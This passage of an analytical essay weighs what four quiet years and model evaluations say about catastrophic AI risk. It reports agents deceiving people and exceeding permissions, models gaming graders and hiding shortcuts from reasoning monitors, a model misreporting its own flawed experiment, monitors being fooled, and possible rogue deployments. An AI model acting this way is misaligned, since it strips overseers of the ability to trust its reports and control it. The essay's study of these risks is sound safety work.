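Some warnings about AI come close to Warren's mistake. Carlsmith suggests that a system with long-term aims might behave well until it was strong enough to win. Good behaviour would then be equally likely from a dangerous system and a safe one, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the behaviour should not change how dangerous we think the system is. Good behaviour should make us more worried only if a dangerous system were more likely than a safe one to behave well. That would also make bad behaviour evidence of safety, which hardly anybody believes.

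Finding a sign usually changes a belief far more than failing to find one. According to Nunley's critique, *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober’s Defense of Common Ancestry*, Sober argues that discoveries of intermediate forms support common ancestry much more strongly than the remaining gaps oppose it. The same holds for a warning sign that appears 20% of the time when a danger is real and 0.1% of the time when it isn't. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds of danger by 200, while not seeing it multiplies them by about 0.8.

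Nunley, who accepts common ancestry, answers that Sober has not dealt with the most serious challenge from the fossil record. Small pieces of negative evidence can also accumulate. Ten independent opportunities for the danger to appear, each with a detection power of 20%, reduce the odds about as much as one with a detection power of 90%. But the opportunities are not independent if a system lacks some necessary ability or is hiding it. Ten quiet months may then all be quiet for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one.

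People who think that the ingredients for catastrophe already exist can explain the lack of one so far by saying that triggers are rare. If a trigger has a 1% chance of occurring each year, there was only about a 4% chance of one in four years, so someone who gave a 10% probability to the ingredients existing should lower it only to about 9.6%. But the same 1% applies to next year, so a rare trigger also makes a catastrophe unlikely soon. Anyone who argues both that the lack of a catastrophe means little and that one is likely within three years has to explain why those years will be different. Possible reasons include more capable systems, weaker safeguards or a system that is waiting for its chance.

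### What four quiet years rule out

Treating each year as a separate trial with the same risk p makes it possible to calculate how much risk a clean record allows. The probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

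| Quiet years | Exact 95% upper limit on yearly risk | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Four quiet years therefore rule out only yearly risks above roughly 53%, in the sense that a higher risk would produce a record this clean less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true risk is lower, which would require a prior. With a yearly risk of 20%, four quiet years would still occur about 41% of the time, and with a risk of 10%, about 66% of the time. At about 1% a year, the low end of Hubinger's estimate if the risk is spread evenly, they would occur about 96% of the time, so the record so far cannot refute his estimate.

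Counting conversations instead of years gives a tight limit on the risk of each conversation, but hardly changes the limit on the risk of a whole year. A trillion harmless conversations would put the upper limit on the risk of disaster from one conversation at about three in a trillion. If the risk were at that limit, another trillion conversations would still carry a 95% chance of at least one disaster.

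An upper limit is also not a best guess. To get one, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every value of p from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand. After s events in n trials, his rule of succession gives the chance of an event in the next trial as

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Given four years without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of one in the next year at 1/6, or about 17%. This is far too high to take seriously as a finding about AI. The rule uses only the count, so it would give the same 17% to any other event that has not happened in four years, however implausible.

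The record is so short that most of the 17% comes from the prior. With no data at all, Laplace's assumption gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year, or 92% if it is applied to monthly risks instead of yearly ones. Someone who starts with an average estimate of 1% a year, and holds it as firmly as if they had started from Laplace's assumption and seen 98 quiet years, would lower their estimate for next year only to about 0.96% after four more quiet years.

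### When the systems keep changing

These calculations also assume that the risk is the same every year, which is a poor assumption when AI's abilities have grown so fast. A model released in 2022 and an agent released in 2026 are so different that years without a catastrophe from the first are not a test of the second.

If the risk of catastrophe changes from year to year, the probability of avoiding one over several years is the product of the yearly probabilities of avoiding one. Suppose the risk was 0.1% in the first year and has doubled every year since. The probability of four years without a catastrophe would be 98.5%. If the doubling continued, the combined risk over the next four years would be about 22%. The absence of a catastrophe in the first four years would not have revealed that the risk was rising.

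Counting them could not have confirmed it either, because the same record fits equally well with the assumption that better safeguards halve the risk every year. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about the systems and the safeguards, such as whether newer models are harder to control. The past four years are most informative about whatever stays the same. If people have used one model heavily for two years, with the same tools and permissions, its record is decent evidence about that model in those conditions. The evidence weakens once someone gives the model control of a payment system or replaces it with a successor.

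### What near misses add

Researchers who have no disasters to count can count near misses. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago may be the clearest example for existential risk, though a record of extinctions alone would omit it. The eruption conceivably reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, according to *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010).

The expected rate of disaster is the rate of dangerous incidents, counting both near misses and disasters, times the chance that an incident ends in disaster. Three incidents in four years is a rate of 0.75 a year. If one in ten ended in disaster, we would expect a disaster about every 13 years. If one in a thousand did, we would expect one about every 1,300 years. The probability that all three incidents end well is 73% in the first case and 99.7% in the second, so three near misses are consistent with both.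 Near misses are therefore good evidence about how often dangerous incidents happen, but much weaker evidence about how often they would end in disaster.

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 can reasonably be called near misses for serious cyber harm, but calling them near misses for human extinction would be a stretch. Many steps lie between breaking into a company's servers and permanently disempowering humanity, and nobody has the data to estimate how often an AI system would complete them. Investigators can learn more by asking what stopped an incident, because the outcome is reassuring if it came from a safeguard that would work again, but not if it came from an engineer's lucky guess.

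### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers have argued that a record without extinction is worthless as evidence, because if humanity had died out, no one would be here to observe the extinction. Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes this selection effect hides, and argue that the effect makes people underestimate the most destructive risks.

In their main example, an eruption like Toba has an even chance of occurring in each million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. After a million years, there is a 50% chance that no eruption has happened and a 5% chance that one has happened and people have survived. Among histories that still contain people, only 5 in 55, or one in eleven, include an eruption. The true probability, one in two, is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the eruption becomes deadlier. They conclude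 that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues thought the size and age of known impact craters might illustrate the effect, since no very large ones are recent. In *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a forum discussion of their paper, one participant replies that huge impacts really have become rarer since about 3.9 billion years ago, and suggests checking other bodies in the solar system, where craters would form whether or not anyone survived on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues had considered the Moon but thought scientists could not yet date enough of its craters precisely. They agree that evidence from outside Earth, such as the number of stars nearby, can avoid the bias.

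Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The one-in-eleven figure is what survivors should expect to see if they already know the true chance of an eruption. Real survivors instead know the frequency of past eruptions and want to infer the chance from it.

Their survival is also evidence. Suppose one eruption occurs in eleven periods and people survive it. They had the same 10% chance of surviving that eruption whether the true chance of an eruption in each period was one in two or one in eleven, so this factor cancels from the likelihood ratio. The remaining terms favour one in eleven by about 72 to 1. People in this position should therefore estimate roughly the rate that the record suggests, without multiplying it by 5.5. The species' long survival makes a high rate of deadly eruptions unlikely, which offsets the bias that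 Ćirković and colleagues identified.

Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who watches Earth from Mars. Only Jill could have observed a fatal eruption, but they know the same history, so Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed their own death, but still has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) defends this kind of inference against Sober, who had argued that such a selection effect undermines an argument that infers a designer of the universe from the physical constants.

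Selection effects can still ruin evidence. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them died young of a heart attack is not evidence about the diet. If the researcher instead picks ten young people at random from those who eat the diet, and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence. Thomas argues that we have to ask how the sample was chosen, and that being unable to observe failure does not by itself spoil the evidence.

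When Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Will Howard objected that survivors would be overconfident, but he withdrew the objection after simulating a simple game. In the game, a player draws balls from a jar, loses at once if one is red, and later has to decide whether to risk another draw. Howard's concern was that every player who gets that far has seen no red balls. But jars with few red balls produce more surviving players, and ordinary Bayesian reasoning already accounts for this.

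Some disagreement remains. Lukas Finnveden found that a small difference can remain if there are several inhabited planets and people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers. In a two-planet example, the more dangerous hypothesis had a probability of 38.5% instead of 35.7%. Toby Crisford, who had questioned the shadow in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, thought that defending it would require a strange choice of which observers to count. Thomas's argument assumes that people match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, which he says is contentious among specialists.

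Ćirković and colleagues have shown that survivors will, on average, find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. Thomas gives good reasons to think this does not justify ignoring the record or raising the estimates based on it. If he is right, there is also little support for the more alarming idea in Turchin's *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) that humanity probably lives in a world where a catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could set it off.

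The anthropic shadow argument matters less for AI than it seems. Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural hazards, and they note that deep history generally reveals little about hazards that people create. The shadow also hides only events that leave no observers. People would be alive to notice a pandemic that killed a hundred million, and they would probably notice their own permanent disempowerment. Even for extinction, ordinary statistics allow a yearly risk of up to about 53% after four years without a catastrophe. This is enough to show that such a short record is weak evidence of safety, without relying on the doubtful shadow argument.

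### Whether there would be a warning

Whether smaller signs would come before a catastrophe depends on how the danger develops. If it grows gradually, failures should become more serious over time. For example, agents might first exceed their permissions, then do expensive damage, then become difficult to shut down. A long absence of such failures would be good evidence against a gradual danger. A sudden danger might give no sign until a system crossed a threshold of ability, or until a system that had been hiding its aims acted on them.

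Suppose someone assigns a 10% probability to an existential danger from AI, split equally between a gradual danger and a sudden one. They think a gradual danger would have produced clear warnings by now with 90% probability, a sudden one would have done so with 20% probability, and a safe world would never produce any. If no warnings had appeared, the total probability of danger would fall to about 4.8%, and the sudden danger would account for eight-ninths of it. This may explain why some people seem to become more worried about a sudden takeover as milder predictions fail. That shift in emphasis is legitimate, provided the total probability goes down.

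Some warnings have appeared, including the July break-ins. On these figures, a warning favours the gradual danger over the sudden one by 4.5 to 1. How much it should raise the total probability of existential danger depends on how often similar incidents would happen in a world without that danger. Even in that world, models that are good at hacking will sometimes hack the wrong target, especially with some of their guardrails off. If such an incident had a 90% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 60% chance in a safe one, seeing it would raise a 10% estimate of existential danger to only about 14%.

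In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that people should not wait for a decisive sign. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of thinking. His argument starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

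Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate to react to signs of a fire mainly because they fear looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that no event before AGI would let people respond to AI in the same way. Each achievement would be open to dispute, because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to need less intelligence than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about how close AGI was.

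Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, so they do not show how often confident predictions of long delays turn out to be right. He concedes that people have also predicted decades and been right.

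His evidence about AI researchers is more direct. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said that scores on the Winograd schemas, a test of whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. Within months a new system had reached about 70%, which was still below the range he had ruled out but much closer to it.

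Yudkowsky also cites a survey in which the aggregate forecast was 44 years for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 121 years for automating every occupation. He takes this difference as a sign that the respondents were giving socially acceptable answers to a question they could not answer. A reader pointed out that the group asked about occupations had first given dates for a series of increasingly difficult ones, and may have pushed the last date back for consistency. That is a good alternative explanation for much of the gap, though it still suggests that nobody should rely heavily on either number.

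Other readers questioned the analogy itself. One noted that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so a society could train itself to respond to a fairly arbitrary milestone. Another objected that fire alarms exist because fires are frequent and observable, and that no one can calibrate an alarm for something that has never happened. A third compared the wait for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Just before the roll that ends the game, the expected wait is still twenty rolls, even for a player who reasons perfectly. If the comparison holds, ordinary uncertainty is enough to explain a lack of warning, without anyone having been foolish or embarrassed.

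Yudkowsky's prediction has held up in one respect. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, and notes that AI reached them without any general agreement that AGI was near. It distinguishes such a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory. The prediction about embarrassment has held up less well. Yudkowsky expected that saying AGI was even ten years away would become acceptable only very shortly before AGI arrived. By September 2026 the head of Anthropic was publicly warning about AI agents seizing the internet within a year. Either the social barrier was weaker than Yudkowsky thought or AGI is very close, and the essay gives no way to tell which.

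One of his readers suggested asking researchers to name their own fire alarm in advance, or to list what they were confident AI would not do within a given number of years. This would make it harder to explain away a sign after it appeared, or to treat whatever happened as confirmation of the danger. Another reader added that people should say how much warning their chosen sign would give, since a sign that appears a week before the danger would leave governments almost no time to act.

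## What tests of AI models have found and what they can miss

Researchers can give a model a task that a catastrophe would require and see how well it does, rather than wait for a warning sign to appear. These tests can measure means and, much less well, motive, but they reveal little about opportunity.

### Help with laboratory biology

A common fear is that AI will give untrained people the skills to make a biological weapon. Models beat experts on some written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practical skills that are hard to put into words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that tested whether the written scores carry over to laboratory work. The 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five harmless laboratory tasks that use skills from virus research,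 in up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous answers, and the people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, completing all three core tasks.

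| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells (one of the core tasks) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The p-value is the chance that the AI group would do at least this well compared with the other group if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

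Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, got cells to grow about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because very few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. Still, the upper end of the interval makes it unlikely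 that the models of mid-2025 multiplied a typical novice's chances by five or ten.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Its designers had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but the actual rates were much lower. At those rates, they calculated, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If someone initially thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it did nothing, learning only that the result was not significant should lower their belief in the doubling from 50% to about 40%. If they were instead comparing a tripling with no effect, their belief in the tripling should fall from 50% to about 22%.

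The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, so more practice might not have closed the gap.

Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some of the tasks. A real project would be harder, so the low completion rates are somewhat reassuring. But they did not measure whether AI helps with the planning and purchasing they left out. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, which would involve better models, better tools and more skilled users.

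### What companies conclude about their own models

Developers also test their own models against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they think a model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

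The lower judgement and the biology trial can both be right, because they concern different models, roughly a year apart. The trial also measured the average effect on novices, while a company that sells a model to millions of people has to consider the most capable malicious user. And a company can treat a model as having reached a capability threshold because it can no longer rule the ability out, which takes less evidence than showing that the model has it.

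OpenAI went further in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold, and that it would at first limit the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, so both had reasons to make their models sound powerful and safe. A finding that makes a company hold back part of its product is more credible than one that lets it sell everything. But calling a model too dangerous to release in full can also advertise its power, so outsiders should want to see the tests behind the claim.

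### How long a model can work alone

To escape human control and stay out of it, an AI system would have to carry out long plans without help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something close to this with its "time horizon". Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then estimated how long a task must take a person for a model to succeed at it half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks and also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

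A model with a horizon of ten hours fails at half the jobs that take a skilled person ten hours. The model may finish such a job in twenty minutes, so the horizon does not measure how long it can work before it breaks down.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months that Bengio and colleagues had cited in February. If that pace lasted another year, the horizon would grow about tenfold, to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

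The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discussed METR's estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks at the time, it had often guessed how long those would take a person, and the best models were close to solving the whole set. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. By March that forecast already seemed much too low to Cotra. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks in between.

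AI models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

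Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found a similar weakness when it gave models its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) set tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. The best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average, but this still counted as failure because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

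OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models, when they were caused by a flaw in its own set-up.

In November, Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The result is slightly less damning than it sounds, because Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models can do, only tasks that models fail will remain.

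METR's and Epoch's results are compatible. Developers can train models intensively on tasks with checkable answers, because a program can reward each success, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this difference makes many forecasts far too aggressive. He compared extrapolations of METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, but his argument is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do three days of work in any job.

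For catastrophic risk, the difference between how models perform on checkable and uncheckable work matters more than their average performance. Breaking into a computer is easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or does not. Running a secret campaign to take power, over months and against people who adapt, requires a kind of judgement that models still do badly on. The tests therefore give more reason to worry about serious cyberattacks than about a takeover in the near term.

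### What models are trying to do

Aims are harder to test than abilities. A model may give a good answer because it aims to help the user, or because it has learned to produce whatever scores well with the grader, the person or program that rates its answers during training. As long as the answers that help the user also score well, the two kinds of model behave identically.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is following its grader's preferences or those of its users or developers. The researchers train the model further on documents written to make it believe that these preferences differ, then watch which it follows. The preferences must conflict because a model taught only that the grader liked a certain programming style might adopt that style simply because it assumed the user liked it too.

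The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and it included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often than the earlier ones.

This is better evidence about motive than most of what Hadshar could find in 2023, because the unintended aim came from an ordinary training method. It bears directly on Carlsmith's worry that developers select for behaviour without controlling the objectives behind it. But it comes from a single run of a 2025 model, without the safety training that developers normally add. Wanting a good score is also very different from wanting power. A system that cared only about its score might have a reason to seize control of the scoring, but that conclusion depends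 on the further premises that Thorstad disputes.

Google has tested for something closer to the feared behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published in October, reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to elicit such sabotage. In rare cases during training, however, the model tried to game its grading. That fits the o3 result fairly well, since the visible problem in both cases is the pursuit of a higher score.

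Models can sometimes tell a test from real use and behave better when they do, so resisting a staged temptation is weaker evidence of good aims than it appears. Højmark and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using training to change what the model believes, so they do not need to stage a scene that it might recognise as a test.

Evaluators can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught it cheating many times. This works only while the written reasoning is candid, and developers can accidentally make it less so. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning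 as well. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a big improvement, because shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Why a test can miss an ability

When a test finds nothing, the result is strong evidence only if the test would probably have detected the capability had the model had it. That depends a good deal on elicitation, the work evaluators do to draw out what a model can do. They can write better instructions, connect the model to useful tools, let it try many times, or train it further on similar tasks. If they skip these steps and the model fails, the test shows what a casual user would get out of the model, which may be less than it can do.

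The number of attempts a model gets makes a large difference to test results. Suppose a model can solve a hard problem in 5% of its attempts. An evaluator who lets it try once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, but one who lets it try sixty times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A 5% success rate is enough for an attacker if each attempt takes little time and money and a success is easy to recognise. Hacking often meets these conditions, but laboratory work seldom does, because an attempt can take days and use up materials.

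Tests of a model's aims can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 uses, a thousand test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it, but it would happen about a hundred times in a million real uses. Training usually involves far more runs than testing, which may be one reason developers sometimes see misbehaviour in training that their tests do not reproduce.

Developers know about these problems. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has sections on elicitation and on testing by outside organisations, and its assessment of chemical and biological risks includes a check for deliberate underperformance. Outside testers still need the developer's help. METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. This was sensible, but it means the independent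 result depends partly on OpenAI's answers being true.

Test results also go out of date as new models are released. The newest model in the biology trial came out in August 2025, and the trial's results appeared six months after its last session. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon on software tasks roughly triples in six months. Nobody knows whether the help models give in a laboratory improves that fast, and it may well improve more slowly, because the obstacle is often a novice's lack of manual skill. But by December 2026, the models tested were all more than fifteen months old, so the trial can't prove that current AI gives novices no help. There also isn't enough evidence to assume that a new trial would find a large effect.

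### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its simplest form is the inability argument, on which a model is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried, or if someone asked it to:

1. Every realistic route to the harm requires the model to succeed at a certain task.
2. A test measures that task, or an easier version of it.
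3. The model fails the test, although the evaluators did their best to help it succeed.
4. Nobody will get much more out of the model in use than the evaluators did.

This argument is attractive because if a model really cannot do something, developers do not need to know whether it would try to, and they do not need safeguards that hold against every clever user. Evaluators can also test an easier version of the task without doing anything dangerous, since a model that fails it will presumably fail the real one.

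Each premise can be wrong. An attacker may find a route that the evaluators overlooked, perhaps by combining several models. The test may be harder than the real task, for example because it allows less time or fewer tools, and then failing it proves little. Evaluators may fail to elicit the model's full ability, or the model may deliberately underperform. After release, other people may build better tools around the model or train it further. A company that keeps its weights private can test again and withdraw the model if necessary, but one that publishes them can't withdraw the model, so its inability argument has to cover every improvement that anyone will make later.

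The argument also stops working once a model passes the test. Anthropic can no longer use it for help with existing kinds of weapons, because it treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached that threshold, and OpenAI can no longer use it for the cyber harms described in its "critical" threshold. Both companies have to argue instead that their safeguards will stop misuse, or that the model's aims are good enough for it to refuse. Those claims are harder to test, because people trying to get past safeguards change tactics after every failure, and there is still little evidence about models' aims.

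The argument that AI models are unable to cause an existential catastrophe still looks fairly good for public models. A lasting takeover would require many abilities at once, including long-term planning when nobody grades the result, and a model that lacks any essential ability would fail. Models that cannot yet meet Epoch's standard for a research project are unlikely to be able to outwit everyone on Earth. I would not extend this argument to systems that only their developers have seen.

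### An ability that outsiders could not have seen

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private and lets computers confirm who they are dealing with. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they had existed all along, with no public sign that anyone had found them.

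The companies also said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer cryptographic methods that rest on different mathematics and have been approved by the US standards agency NIST. Organisations can therefore protect themselves by switching to those standards. Both companies have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, from several years away. They told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods.

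Outsiders cannot judge the severity because the companies have not named the affected algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The agency saw no immediate threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the danger is serious for the most sensitive networks but few people could exploit it yet.

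Someone who tested every public model in November could have correctly found that none had this ability and still been wrong about what AI could do. Even close access may not solve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The case is also partly reassuring, because the developers' own tests found the ability before release and defenders got a head start. The companies have not described how much the models did by themselves, and they have reported no attempt by a model to use the weaknesses. One hidden ability is also weak evidence of how many others there are.

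In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. By then, a stronger model had already found a flaw in something people relied on. Outsiders could not have known this, but a careful reader of the paper could have guessed that it might happen soon.

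## What has been observed in real use and inside AI companies

AI companies use their strongest models for their own engineering, sometimes before release, so the first signs of trouble could well appear where outsiders cannot see them. In early 2026, four of these companies gave METR inside access.

### Inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

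The agents were most capable on tasks where success was easy to check. They completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the abilities that a hidden group of agents would need most.

Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, sometimes egregiously, to finish the work or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

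Models' opportunity to misbehave depended largely on monitoring, which caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. This overstates how easily a model could have done the same, because the monitors did not cover the researcher's own notes. METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the notes. A model would not have had this privacy, because the models of the time had to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult.

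METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a priority. This is good evidence that no takeover was close in March 2026. It is weaker evidence about what agents could do at a company that suspects nothing and so isn't investigating. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

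METR discloses that the companies could influence what it published. They had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR noted where this happened only if it judged the withheld details highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also have left partway through without public notice. METR needs good relations with these companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

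These limits probably affect the details more than the main conclusion, which a company would have been unlikely to choose for itself. The possibility that a company left silently is a more serious obstacle to generalising, since a company with worse results would have had more reason to leave.

### The Hugging Face break-in

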